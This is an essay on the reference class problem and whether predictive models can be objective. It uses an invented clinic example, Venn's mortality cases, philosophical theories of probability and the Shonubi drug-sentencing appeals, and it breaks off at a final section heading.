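# Can a Predictive Model Be Objective? Information, Framing and the Reference Class Problem

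## Two calibrated forecasts for one person

A predictive model is a rule that takes recorded facts about a case and returns a probability, such as the probability that a patient will die in hospital, that a released prisoner will offend again, or that it will rain tomorrow. Doctors, courts, insurers and weather services use such models, and people often take the number they are given as a fact about themselves, like their height or blood group. Yet two models can give the same person very different probabilities even when each model's probabilities match, on average, how often the event happens. The usual cause is the reference class problem. Every person belongs to many groups, the event happens at a different rate in each, and there is no obvious rule for choosing which group's rate to use. The Victorian logician John Venn worried about this, and philosophers, statisticians, lawyers and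 computer scientists still disagree about whether one of the competing models must be objectively correct, and what "objective" could mean if none is.

A probability is a number from 0, for an impossible event, to 1, for a certain one. The statistician Philip Dawid notes in *On Individual Risk* (2014) that the main schools of thought largely accept the same mathematical rules for these numbers but disagree about what the numbers describe.

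### One table, four answers

Suppose a clinic follows 400 patients for a year and records which of them have an emergency admission. The clinic also knows whether each patient smokes (A) and whether they exercise regularly (B). The numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Patients | Admissions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| A only | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |
| B only | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
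| Neither | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 400 | 160 | 0.4 |

A feature is a recorded property of a case that a model may use. The features in this table are smoking and exercise. A real hospital would add age, blood pressure and many others.

Ruth is a new patient who smokes and exercises. A forecaster who ignores both features gives her the overall admission rate, 0.4. One who looks only at smoking finds 120 admissions among 200 smokers and gives her 0.6. One who looks only at exercise finds 60 admissions among the 200 patients who exercise and gives her 0.3. One who uses both features finds 50 admissions among the 100 patients who smoke and exercise, and gives her 0.5. Ruth's probability of admission therefore ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on which features the forecaster uses.

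None of these forecasters has miscounted, and all four models are calibrated. A model is calibrated over a stated set of cases when its predicted probabilities agree with the observed frequencies in that set. Benedikt Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, says that the predictions for the set should add up to the number of events that occur. The natural first check is to count how many of the people who receive the same prediction have the event.

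| Model | Ruth | Every prediction the model makes, with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 0.4 | 0.4 for 400 people (160 admissions) |
| Smoking only | 0.6 | 0.6 for 200 people (120); 0.2 for 200 people (40) |
| Exercise only | 0.3 | 0.3 for 200 people (60); 0.5 for 200 people (100) |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 for 100 people each (50, 70, 10 and 30) |

The models differ in their information base, Dawid's term for everything a forecaster may use when making a prediction. The smoking model has one fact per patient, and the model with both features has two.

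We can also describe this difference in terms of groups. A reference class is the group of cases whose observed frequency of an outcome is used as the probability for one case. Ruth's could be all patients, smokers, people who exercise, or smokers who exercise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Alan Hájek asks how likely he is to live to 80. He belongs to the classes of males, non-smokers, and philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname, and the survival rate presumably varies across most of these classes.

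The gap between the smoking model and the exercise model extends beyond Ruth's group. The two models differ by 30 percentage points for patients with both features and for patients with neither, who together make up half the clinic. In *Contradictory Predictions*, Burdzy and Pal (2019) consider two experts who share one view of the world but have different information. They prove a sharp upper bound on the probability that the experts will give radically different estimates, meaning that some arrangement of information reaches the bound. Two experts can therefore disagree widely even when both are competent and share the same outlook.

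### Why not use everything?

An obvious reply is that the model with both features is the right one, and the counts for Ruth's own group give this some support. Among the 100 smokers who exercise, the smoking model predicts 60 admissions and the exercise model predicts 30, but the true count is 50. The model with both features predicts the correct number for this group, for all smokers and for all who exercise. Dawid agrees that a forecaster who has the more detailed information should use it.

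But the clinic could always record something more. Let C be a family history of heart disease. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people in Ruth's group have C, and that 32 of them had an admission, as did 18 of the other 60. Ruth's probability is now 0.8 if she has C and 0.3 if she does not. The earlier figure of 0.5 was still calculated correctly, since 32 and 18 add up to the same 50 admissions. Dawid shows that this holds quite generally in the long run, with forecasts based on more information varying around the forecasts based on less and averaging out to them.

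If Ruth's forecasts approached a limit as the clinic added more facts about her, that limit could count as her real risk. Dawid calls it the "deep" risk and finds little reason to believe in it. Evidence for it would be hard to get, because each added detail shrinks the group of people who match Ruth, until only she is left. The frequency in that group is then 0 or 1, and the clinic won't know which until the year is over.

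Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.6 means the same thing for everyone who gets it, although people often value it because it appears to. The smoking model gives 0.6 both to smokers who exercise, whose group's rate is 0.5, and to smokers who don't, whose group's rate is 0.7. According to *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), the "same meaning" idea tacitly assumes a solution to the reference class problem. But anyone who had a general method of finding each person's right class could look up the rate there, and would no longer need calibration as a safeguard.

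The invented clinic has a real counterpart in intensive care. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes a comparison in which Lemeshow, Klar and Teres applied two models of death in intensive care, APACHE II and MPM II, to the same 11,320 patients. The models had similar calibration and were similarly good at separating patients who died from patients who lived. Their average predictions differed by one percentage point, but the two probabilities were more than 20 points apart for 19.8% of patients and between 10 and 20 points apart for another 19.1%. APACHE II uses 12 risk factors and MPM II uses 13, and they share only three (coma, blood oxygen, and creatinine, a measure of kidney function).

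Stern uses a counting exercise to show that such gaps can arise without statistical error, which a defender of true individual risks could blame for them. There are nine ways to divide six patients, three of whom will have the event, into a high-risk group of three with two events and a low-risk group of three with one. All nine are equally well calibrated and separate the patients equally well, but every patient is in the high-risk group in some divisions and the low-risk group in others.

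### What the number is about

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in some group in which the event happens. The figure of 0.6 then describes smokers as a group, and it applies to Ruth only as one of them. The probability explicitly depends on a group, so this reading offers little to someone who wants a number for Ruth alone.

On the degree-of-belief reading, a probability measures how confident a particular person is, given what that person knows. The usual way to measure this confidence is by betting. Your degree of belief in Ruth's admission is 0.5 if half a unit is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if she is admitted and nothing otherwise. This kind of probability can apply directly to a single case. However, a sensible bettor will want to consult frequencies before naming a price, and then has to decide which ones to use.

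### Four choices behind a prediction

The forecaster's choice of features is the most visible of the decisions that affect a prediction, and it is the only reason the forecasts in the table above differ.

A second choice is which other cases to treat as similar to this one. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. A forecaster could use Karl's failure rate in his other exams, or the failure rate of other students in statistics. Each is a reasonable basis for a bet if the forecaster has no particular knowledge about the students or the exams, but the two rates will typically differ. It is not obvious how to combine them, although Dawid points out that advanced mathematics provides a way in principle. The choice is unavoidable when records are detailed, because no two cases match exactly and any model must rely on similar ones. The forum post *Multitudinous outside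 views* makes the same point about the common advice to start from the rate of similar events, because one needs some idea of similarity to pick the events.

A model's forecast depends on the population behind its data, even when the features stay the same. Suppose that a second clinic has 300 smokers who exercise and 100 who do not, with the same admission rates as before, 0.5 and 0.7. It will record 150 admissions in the first group and 70 in the second, so its smoking model gives Ruth 0.55, where the first clinic's gave 0.6. The forecasts differ only because the clinics have different proportions of smokers who exercise. Höltgen similarly observes that different mortality tables can give different life expectancies for exactly the same class of person.

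Finally, someone has to define the outcome, including whether a night under observation or a transfer from another hospital counts as an emergency admission. Höltgen gives the example of weather forecasting, where someone must decide how much rain counts as "no rain" and over what area, and holds that such definitions depend on value judgements. Under another definition, the clinic's 160 admissions could be 140 or 190, even though the same things happened to the patients.

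### Four senses of "objective"

People who ask whether a model is objective may mean any of four properties. A model can have one without another, and the nine cases below test each property.

A model is objective as true if it gives the one probability that the world fixes. On this view, Ruth has an individual risk, the probability that this event will happen to her, and at most one of the four forecasts equals it. Philosophers call a probability that exists in the world regardless of what anyone knows a chance. Propensity theorists defend something of this kind; the American philosopher Charles Peirce compared a die's tendency to land a certain way to a person's habit. Checking calibration cannot settle whether Ruth has such a chance, since all four models pass either way. Dawid thinks nobody should judge his forecasts as estimates of objective individual risks, because nobody could know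 the risks and, besides, "there are no such things!"

A more modest sense is objectivity given the information: anyone with the same information ought to make the same prediction. Everyone who has the first table, and knows only that Ruth smokes and exercises, should say 0.5. Philosophers call the strong form of this the Uniqueness Thesis, the claim that a body of evidence permits only one rational probability. It looks compelling when the groups are large, but less so when they are small. Suppose the clinic had only three patients like Ruth, all of whom were admitted. Counting gives her a probability of 1. Laplace's rule of succession, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, which gives 4/5. Both calculations use the same information, so anyone who defends uniqueness has to explain which method is rationally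 required.

Objectivity by test means that outcomes can show publicly that one model is worse than another. If a fifth forecaster gives every smoker 0.9, she predicts 180 admissions among the clinic's 200 smokers, and anyone can count that there were only 120. Dawid bases what objectivity he allows on tests like this, which compare forecasts with events and never with "true" probabilities. He also reports a theorem that if two forecasters use the same information base, and each remains calibrated on every group the base can pick out, their forecasts must converge as the sequence of cases grows. But the theorem leaves the number for any single person open, no method can guarantee such forecasts in general, and a change of information base changes the valid answers. The results also depend on which test is used. All four of the clinic's models pass when tested on their own predictions, three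 fail on Ruth's group, and an overall measure such as the Brier score (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) would rank them. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that even models that fit the data on a large collection of reference classes can disagree widely about individuals.

The last sense of objectivity is freedom from values, meaning that no one's aims or preferences affect the choice of model. Stern thinks a clinician's judgement affects the choice of method but not the calculation of a risk. Höltgen thinks the choice should depend on the user's purpose, since different methods can be calibrated on different sets of cases and people care about different sets. A clinic that wants to know how many smokers to plan for can use the smoking model just as well, because it gets the total of 120 right, but Ruth's doctor has reason to want the finer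 model. Dawid suggests that in a parole hearing it may be worth restricting the forecaster by statute to a few approved characteristics, which would make the forecasts cruder but easier to validate.

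## John Smith's chance of living to 61

When the forecasters in the clinic disagreed about Ruth, their answers could be compared because the clinic had counted admissions among patients who both smoked and exercised. John Venn wanted to know what to do without such a count. In a book on probability first published in 1866, he begins with an easy case. Eight out of ten men aged 50 live eleven more years, so a forecaster can predict that about 800 of a thousand such men will reach 61. It is harder to predict whether one man, John Smith, will do so, because the forecaster has to find the right statistic for him.

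Venn says that Smith has no single class to which he properly belongs, though men of his age may seem the natural class to count. Smith is a man, a vertebrate and an animal, and he also has tuberculosis and comes from a northern climate. Some of these classes lie inside others and some only overlap. Examining Smith more closely reveals more classes. Venn concludes that there are "no logical grounds of decision" between them, and that the forecaster must rely on some outside consideration.

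This problem does not arise in ordinary logic, as Venn shows with another John Smith, aged 30, who lives in India and has cancer. Suppose we know that some men live to 50, that some residents of India live to 50, and that nobody with this cancer lives five years. Nothing about Smith follows from the first two facts, but it follows from the third that he will not live to 50. True statements of this kind can never contradict one another. The problem arises with proportions. Venn supposes that 98 in 100 men aged 30 live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. All three figures can be correct, yet each would give us a different degree of confidence that Smith will live through the year.

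### How narrow a class?

Venn thought the problem was mild when the classes are nested, each inside a broader one. Nobody would judge Smith's chance of survival from the death rate of animals in general, because he has so little in common with most animals. A narrower class contains cases more like him. But many of Smith's attributes are rare, so in practice a class defined by all of them would have too few members to give a stable average. The forecaster therefore drops attributes one at a time, and stops when the larger number of cases no longer makes up for their being less like Smith.

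To illustrate this trade-off, suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 Englishmen aged 50 lived to 61, as did 10 of 25 consumptive Englishmen of the same age. If we treat each group as a random sample, the 95% margin of error is less than one percentage point around 0.8 for the large group and about 19 points around 0.4 for the small one. The small group is still the better guide to Smith, because even the top of its range (0.59) is well below 0.8. But if 17 of the 25 had lived, the small group's range would be about 0.50 to 0.86. A forecaster could not then tell whether consumption made any difference, and might reasonably use the figure for all Englishmen.

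Insurers already worked this way in Venn's time. They charged consumptives a much higher premium because consumption changes mortality so much. For accidents, they sorted trades into ordinary, hazardous and extra-hazardous instead of setting a separate rate for each trade.

### Englishmen and consumptives in Madeira

The difficulty is much worse when neither class lies inside the other. Venn imagines that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen and helps nine out of ten consumptives. He admits that the figures are fanciful, but both could be true. Smith is a consumptive Englishman, and without figures for people who are both, we cannot tell whether he should go.

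The two statistics leave his case almost entirely open. Suppose that 1,000 Englishmen and 1,000 consumptives go to Madeira, where the climate harms 900 of the Englishmen and helps the other 100, and helps 900 of the consumptives and harms the other 100. Some people belong to both groups. At most 100 of them can be harmed, since only 100 consumptives are, and at most 100 can be helped, since only 100 Englishmen are.

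| Consumptive Englishmen | Number harmed | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 to 50 | 0 to 1 |
| 100 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 1 |
| 150 | 50 to 100 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.5 |

If consumptive Englishmen are few, Madeira might harm all of them or none. The figures for Englishmen and for consumptives limit the share who are harmed only when the two groups overlap heavily, and Venn's forecaster does not know how much they overlap.

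Venn says that someone who had to choose would go by the figures for consumptives, because the state of a man's lungs probably affects his health more than his birthplace does. This is sensible, but it relies on medical knowledge that neither statistic includes. The proper remedy is to collect figures for consumptive Englishmen. Similarly, when a new drug suits a patient's disease but not his constitution, a doctor collects figures for patients who share both.

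An insurance office is better placed than Smith. It could insure him as an Englishman or as a consumptive, and either rate would be right in the long run if the mix of customers stayed the same. But the mix would soon change, because consumptive Englishmen would notice that the premium for consumptives was lower and would all choose it. Among customers in Madeira, the English class would then lose its healthiest members and the consumptive class would gain its least healthy, so both tables would be wrong. Venn calls forecasts that make themselves wrong in this way "suicidal prophecies".

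Smith may complain that his life cannot have two values. Venn replies that each value is an average over men in certain circumstances, and the average may well differ between circumstances. Neither number is a fact about Smith, so on this view no model can be objective in the sense of giving the one true probability for him. But Venn does not think the choice of class is arbitrary. He thinks its members should resemble Smith in as many ways as possible, as long as there are enough of them.

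### Reichenbach's rule

In 1949 Hans Reichenbach, a German-born philosopher who defended the frequency reading of probability, turned Venn's advice into the rule that a forecaster should use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, divide the rule into two steps. The forecaster takes the frequency in some class as a degree of belief about one member, and prefers narrower classes to wider ones. In their example, Eric has jaundice, 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and the doctor has no figures for any narrower class that Eric belongs to. The doctor should then believe to degree 0.8 that Eric has hepatitis. Almost everyone finds this reasonable, though Bacchus and colleagues add that no such answer is correct in an absolute sense.

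It is harder to say what makes a statistic reliable. Bacchus and colleagues consider a permissive reading, on which a statistic is reliable if it places the frequency in any interval smaller than 0 to 1. But then a narrow class whose frequency is known only to lie between 0.01 and 1 would displace the figure of 0.8, and the doctor would know almost nothing. *Computing Reference Classes* (2013) requires statistics to be adequately precise, for instance by giving a narrow interval. How narrow the interval must be depends on how much error the user can tolerate, so the choice of class still depends on the user's aims.

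Preferring narrower classes also causes trouble if anything may count as a class. One possible class contains Eric and every patient who has jaundice but not hepatitis. This class is narrower than the class of patients with jaundice, and we know that the frequency of hepatitis in it is almost zero. By Reichenbach's rule, the doctor should now be nearly certain that Eric doesn't have hepatitis. Nobody would accept this conclusion, but the rule can't avoid it without some account of which classes are legitimate.

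The rule gives no answer in Madeira. One class is narrower than another when it lies inside it, but the classes of Englishmen and consumptives overlap without either containing the other. Narrowness is therefore only a partial order, meaning that some pairs of classes have no ranking. Counting members would rank every pair, but the smaller class may be small for reasons unrelated to lung disease. Like Venn, Reichenbach advised finding out more about people who belong to both classes. In *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, he shows why this is necessary. The separate probabilities of two attributes do not determine the probability of both together, and a third number is needed for how closely the attributes go together. Similarly, the survival rates of Englishmen and of consumptives in Madeira do not determine the rate for people who are both.

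A forecaster with unlimited records would face the opposite problem, because Smith's class would soon shrink to Smith alone, as Ruth's did. Twenty-five yes-or-no facts allow more than 33 million combinations, which is more than the number of people in England when Venn wrote. The rule stops at a larger class because it requires reliable statistics, but this makes Smith's probability depend on which tables people have compiled. If a registry published a new table, the probability would change even though nothing about Smith had. This is a serious objection to the view that the rule finds Smith's real risk, but not to treating the probability as a degree of belief, which ought to change with the evidence.

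### Von Mises declines to answer

The Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises drew the stricter conclusion that Smith, as an individual, has no probability of dying. He defined probability only for a collective, an endless sequence of similar events that meets two conditions. The frequency of the outcome must approach a limit, and that limit must be the same in any subsequence whose members are chosen without using their own outcomes. An insurer's records of men aged 40 might give a death rate of about 1.1% a year. That rate is a property of the collective, and von Mises thought it meaningless to speak of one man's own probability of dying.

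Von Mises's position is consistent, and an insurer could work with it. But people consult probabilities mostly to make single decisions, and Smith still has to decide whether to sail. The main objection, as stated in *Analysis of classical and quantum mechanical concepts of probability (2024)*, is that von Mises asks us to ignore the problem instead of solving it.

The frequency in an endless sequence depends not only on which events are in it but also on their order. Even numbers make up half of the positive integers listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If we list two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ...), every integer still appears exactly once, but the even numbers make up only a third. A frequentist who has settled on a class therefore still has to choose an order. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, calls this the reference sequence problem.

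### Salmon's homogeneous classes

Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher who studied under Reichenbach, proposed judging a class by its make-up instead of its size. He called a class A homogeneous for an outcome B if, for every admissible property C, B is as frequent among the As that are also C as among all the As. His rule is to use the broadest homogeneous class. If hair colour makes no difference to survival, dividing Smith's class by hair colour only leaves less data for the estimate. Ruth's group of smokers who exercise was not homogeneous, because the frequency of the outcome within it varied with family history.

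Homogeneity explains the conflict in Madeira better than narrowness does. If both classes were homogeneous, consumptive Englishmen would come to harm at both the English rate of 0.9 and the consumptive rate of 0.1, which is impossible. The members of at least one class must therefore differ in some relevant way. Two homogeneous classes that share members must have the same rate, so a forecaster who had found one would not need to worry about the others.

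The main objection is that we may never find a homogeneous class. Whether a class is homogeneous depends on which properties C we may use to divide it. Living to 61 is itself a property, and it splits any class of 50-year-olds into people with a rate of 1 and people with a rate of 0. Salmon has to exclude it and anything that amounts to the same thing. Even then, if the causes of a man's death are already at work when he is 50, some fact about his body will divide the class further. Homogeneous classes with a rate between 0 and 1 would then exist only where the outcome is undetermined. Nor could anyone check that a class is homogeneous, because, according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), nobody can verify with finite data a requirement that covers every possible way of dividing the data. Salmon recognised a weaker kind of homogeneity, which a class has when we know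 of no relevant way to divide it. Forecasters can use that version, but it depends on what they know.

### Kyburg's rules

The philosopher Henry Kyburg accepted this dependence and built it into the definition of probability. *Objective Probability* (2013) gives a simple version of his approach, which starts from a list of potential reference classes, a list of properties, and a body of knowledge. Smith's probability of living to 61 is x if we know that he belongs to a class on the list in which the proportion who live to 61 is x, and if that class lies inside every other class that we know he belongs to and for which we know a different proportion.

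Suppose that the body of knowledge contains the proportions who live to 61 among Englishmen of 50 (0.8), consumptives of 50 (0.5) and consumptive Englishmen of 50 (0.4). The last class lies inside both of the others, so Smith's probability is 0.4. Without the figure for consumptive Englishmen, the other two classes conflict, and because neither lies inside the other, the definition gives no number. In Kyburg's fuller theory, probabilities are intervals, and an unresolved conflict gives an interval wide enough to cover the rival figures. For Smith in Madeira, that would run from 0.1 to 0.9. This interval accurately reflects what the forecaster knows, but it won't help Smith decide about the voyage.

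Kyburg's definition makes probability objective given the information, because any two people who share the body of knowledge and the list of classes will calculate the same answer. The main objection is that the list has to leave out the artificial class that contains Eric and the patients without hepatitis, and the definition gives no reason for doing so. Two forecasters who know exactly the same things but allow different classes can reach different probabilities.

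Bacchus and colleagues tried to avoid having to choose a reference class. They consider every possible world, meaning every way the terms of the forecaster's vocabulary could apply to a population of a given size, and use the principle of indifference to treat all these worlds as equally likely. The degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis is the share of worlds in which he has it, among those that fit what the doctor knows, in the limit as the population grows. They prove that the preference for more specific classes and the habit of ignoring irrelevant facts both follow from this procedure, which is an advance on assuming them. However, the set of worlds depends on the vocabulary, so a doctor who describes patients in different terms starts from different worlds.

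### Hájek's argument that nobody escapes

Hájek argues that the other leading accounts of probability share the frequency interpretation's reference class problem whenever they are informative enough to be useful. Philosophers have often treated the problem as a fatal objection to the frequency interpretation in particular, and inferred that probability must be something else.

On the classical account, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens. The answer depends on how one divides up the cases, just as it depended earlier on the choice of reference class. If Smith either lives to 61 or does not, there are two cases and his probability of living to 61 is a half. If he may die in any one of the next eleven years or survive them all, there are twelve cases and it is a twelfth.

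The logical account, which Rudolf Carnap developed most fully, treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. The support for Smith's survival depends on whether the evidence is that he is English, that he is consumptive, or both. One can insist on using all the available evidence, but Carnap's measure of support also depends on the formal language in which the evidence is written.

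Propensity theorists say that a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. In Karl Popper's early version, the set-up has to be repeatable, so someone must decide which of Smith's circumstances a repetition has to share. His age and the state of his lungs clearly count, but it is less clear whether the ship he sails on does. Other propensity theorists avoid the question by attaching the propensity to the complete state of the world at one moment. That state never recurs and nobody could measure its tendencies, so it is unclear why Smith should bet according to them.

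Subjective accounts divide in the same way. Radical subjectivists such as Bruno de Finetti require only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another. They avoid choosing a reference class, but on their view a friend who gives Smith a 99% chance of reaching 61 and a friend who gives him 1% are equally rational, and Smith has no reason to listen to either. Most subjectivists require more. They may want beliefs to match known frequencies, known chances or an expert's opinion, and then they have to say which frequencies, chances or expert to use.

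The accounts of probability that escape the reference class problem are what Hájek calls "no-theory" theories, which leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's reasoning or action. He argues account by account, so he does not rule out a future account that is both informative and free of the problem. A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them on new evidence, might also object that a rational person uses everything they know. But the Bayesian needs an opinion about consumptive Englishmen in Madeira before seeing any evidence about them. If that opinion is based on the figures for the English and the figures for consumptives, the Bayesian must decide how much weight to give each.

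### One problem dissolved and one left over

Hájek then separates two versions of the problem. The metaphysical version is about what Smith's probability is, given that he belongs to so many classes. The epistemological version is about which of the many probabilities he should rely on when forming a belief or making a decision. The first corresponds roughly to objectivity as truth, and the second to objectivity given the information.

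Hájek's solution to the metaphysical problem is to deny that Smith has an unconditional probability of living to 61. In the standard mathematics, the probability of B is basic, and the probability of B given A is defined as the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of A. Hájek instead treats conditional probability as basic. Smith has one probability of living to 61 given that he is an Englishman of 50 and another given that he is a consumptive Englishman of 50. Both can be correct, just as Leeds can be north of London and south of Edinburgh. The question of Smith's probability without any condition is incomplete, like the question of whether Leeds is north.

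Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, had already written probability as a relation between a reference class and an attribute class, and he built his axioms on this two-place form from the start. He called a probability statement that omits the reference class "elliptic" and held that it was acceptable only when the context makes the class obvious.

Hájek grants that the epistemological problem remains. Smith's probability of harm in Madeira is 0.9 given that he is English and 0.1 given that he is consumptive, and these two probabilities don't contradict each other. But he needs a single number to decide whether to sail or stay. He wants the probability given everything he knows about himself, and there are no data for that.

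Not everyone would give up the metaphysical question as Hájek does. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), von Mises could hope to solve it, because his two conditions on a collective might determine a correct class even if nobody could find out which it is. The paper also defends typicality frequentism, on which a physical theory fixes the right class, a solution Salmon had also mentioned. That is plausible for a coin or a gas, but there is no physical theory from which anyone could derive the class for a consumptive in Madeira, so even a defender of this view would be left with the same practical problem as Hájek.

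### Replies

*The propensity theory* (2007), printed directly after Hájek's article in *Synthese*, is in effect a reply to it. It is an attempt to rescue propensities by combining a theory of decision with Judea Pearl's approach to causality, which represents causes and effects as a network of variables. The condition of Smith's lungs affects his survival directly and his birthplace mostly does not, so a causal model would replace Venn's hunch about the consumptives with a reasoned choice. But someone still has to decide which variables go into the network, and a causal diagram does not by itself show how Madeira's climate acts on English lungs.

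Doctors face the question every day. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), a response to the philosopher Jonathan Fuller, argues that they still face it if they treat a patient's risk as a degree of belief instead of a property of the patient. On this argument, the hard part is to say which objective considerations ought to constrain the belief, and a doctor who calls 0.4 a belief has the same choice of patient groups as one who calls it a propensity. This agrees with Hájek's treatment of the constrained subjectivist.

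More recent work deals with large numbers of cases instead of one. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* aims to bring competing forecasts into line with each other and with the data, but does not claim to find the true probability for one person. Höltgen goes further and holds that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem".

Höltgen begins by criticising Hájek's solution. Hájek had supposed that frequentists could at least state Smith's probability of living to 61 given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50. Höltgen objects that this number is not fixed either, because mortality tables can differ even for the same class. A prediction needs both a description of the case and a predictor, the function that turns the description into a number, and choosing the description does not determine the predictor. The criticism is fair. A table from the 1850s and one from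 the 1860s would both contain consumptive Englishmen of 50, and Hájek's condition does not determine which table to use. He could add the decade to the condition, but then he would also need to add the town, the hospital and whatever else differed between the tables.

Höltgen thinks that once we accept that all probabilities depend on such choices, there is no further question about which class is right, and the user's purpose can settle the choice of method. Venn's insurance office could easily follow this advice. But users need a reason to expect a method to be calibrated, and for Höltgen that reason is its past performance. If a method's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average over a whole population of cases, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 0.05. A good record on 500 cases is therefore good evidence about the population they came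 from.

A good calibration record is evidence about Smith only if he comes from the same population as the people in it, and whether to count him among the English or the consumptives was the original question. Höltgen acknowledges that calibration carries over only to sets that we can think of as drawn from the same population, and that it takes experience to judge which situations are similar. So the argument explains why we need not look for Smith's one true class, but we still have to choose a class. Höltgen is also cautious about important decisions that a person makes only a few times, because nobody can count on calibration over a handful of cases. A good record still gives some reason to trust a single forecast, but Höltgen suggests that people in this position may do better to be more averse to risk than they would be with many small bets.

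## How much heroin did Charles Shonubi carry?

A judge has to pass a sentence, whereas John Smith could stay in England if he distrusted the statistics about Madeira. In 1992 Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in Brooklyn, had to decide how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled into the United States over eight trips. Customs officers had weighed the heroin from only one trip.

Cardamone (1993) gives the facts in the opinion on the first appeal, *United States of America v. Charles O. Shonubi*. Shonubi, a Nigerian who lived in New Jersey, landed at John F. Kennedy Airport (JFK) on 10 December 1991 and consented to an X-ray. While in detention he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. His passport recorded five journeys to Nigeria in 15 months, but his absences from work suggested eight. He earned $12,000 a year as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and each ticket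 cost at least $900. Weinstein inferred that Shonubi had smuggled heroin on all eight trips, and the appeal judges agreed.

The federal sentencing rules based the punishment on total drug weight, including drugs from related trips that prosecutors had not charged. For a person with no criminal record, 400 to 700 grams of heroin meant 78 to 97 months in prison, and three to ten kilograms meant 151 to 188 months. Weinstein multiplied 427.4 grams by eight, got 3,419.2 grams, and sentenced Shonubi to 151 months.

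### Estimating the other seven loads

The appeal court vacated the sentence in 1993. It accepted that Shonubi had made eight trips but found no proof that he had carried 427.4 grams on each of the other seven. It required "specific evidence" of quantity, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony. Weinstein then heard from several statisticians. Their main data were reports on 117 other Nigerians whom officers had arrested at JFK with swallowed heroin during the period of Shonubi's trips. *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997), the opinion on the second appeal, describes their methods, which give these totals for the eight trips.

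| Method | Total in grams |
|---|---|
| Shonubi's last load, eight times | 3,419 |
| Mean load of the 117 for seven trips, plus his last load | 3,452 |
| Median load of the 117 for seven trips, plus his last load | 3,329 |
| Loads that rise in equal steps to his last load | 1,930 |
| Loads that rise more slowly at first | 1,479 |
| Weinstein's own model, counting all eight trips | 2,110 |
| Weinstein's own model, counting only the two most certain trips | 752 |

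The two rising estimates came from David Schum, one of the court-appointed experts. He put a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons, considered the task of swallowing them, and concluded that couriers must learn to do it. He therefore assumed that Shonubi carried on his first trip the smallest load any of the 117 had carried.

The government's expert, David Boyum, also used a simulation, in which a computer drew seven loads at random from the 117, added them up, and repeated this 100,000 times. In three quarters of the runs the total was more than 2,712.6 grams, which is over three kilograms with the last load added. But the simulation treats Shonubi's seven trips as if seven unrelated couriers had made them. If a courier tends to carry about the same amount each time, heavy and light loads no longer average out, and the spread of the totals is about 2.6 times as wide (the square root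 of seven). Three quarters of the runs would then exceed only about 2,200 grams, which is below three kilograms even with the last load added. The data on the 117 loads can't show which assumption is right unless some of the couriers were caught more than once.

Weinstein settled on a total between one and three kilograms. This put Shonubi in a lower sentencing band than before, but the appeal court had also ordered an increase for lying under oath, which brought the range back to 151 to 188 months. Weinstein again imposed a sentence of 151 months.

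### What he did and what 117 others did

The appeal court vacated the sentence a second time. Newman explained that specific evidence had to concern Shonubi's own drug dealings, but the airport records showed what 117 other people had done. The court was strict because the sentencing rules punished uncharged conduct as severely as conduct that led to a conviction. It left open whether statistics might help where some specific evidence of quantity existed.

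Weinstein pointed out that the figure of 427.4 grams was itself an estimate, because a chemist had weighed the heroin in four of the 103 balloons and multiplied the average by 103. Newman answered that Shonubi had not objected to that estimate, that it concerned the crime the jury had convicted him of, and that the four balloons were Shonubi's own.

The defence's statistician, Michael Finkelstein, drew a more useful distinction between the balloons and the couriers. The chemist had picked the four balloons at random, so each balloon was equally likely to be chosen. The 117 couriers were in the data because they had been caught, whereas Shonubi got through on the seven trips in question. If officers catch heavily loaded couriers more often, the average load of the 117 is too high an estimate for trips that ended without an arrest.

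The court ordered a sentence based on 427.4 grams, plus the increase for lying. That made the range 97 to 121 months, and Shonubi got 97. Weinstein (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, welcomed the shorter sentence but objected to the reasoning. Under the federal rules of evidence, anything that makes a fact more or less probable is relevant, and he found no basis in them for a special category of "specific" evidence.

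The ruling assigns zero grams to seven trips on which, according to both courts, Shonubi smuggled heroin. As an estimate, zero is certainly wrong, and any of the figures in the table is probably closer to the truth. The ruling makes sense only as a rule about what the state must prove before it adds years to a sentence. In *The Specific Evidence Rule*, Kotsoglou (2022) takes this view and argues that a legal system adopts such a rule because it values personal autonomy, and that no scientific finding could show the rule to be right or wrong.

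### The classes nobody used

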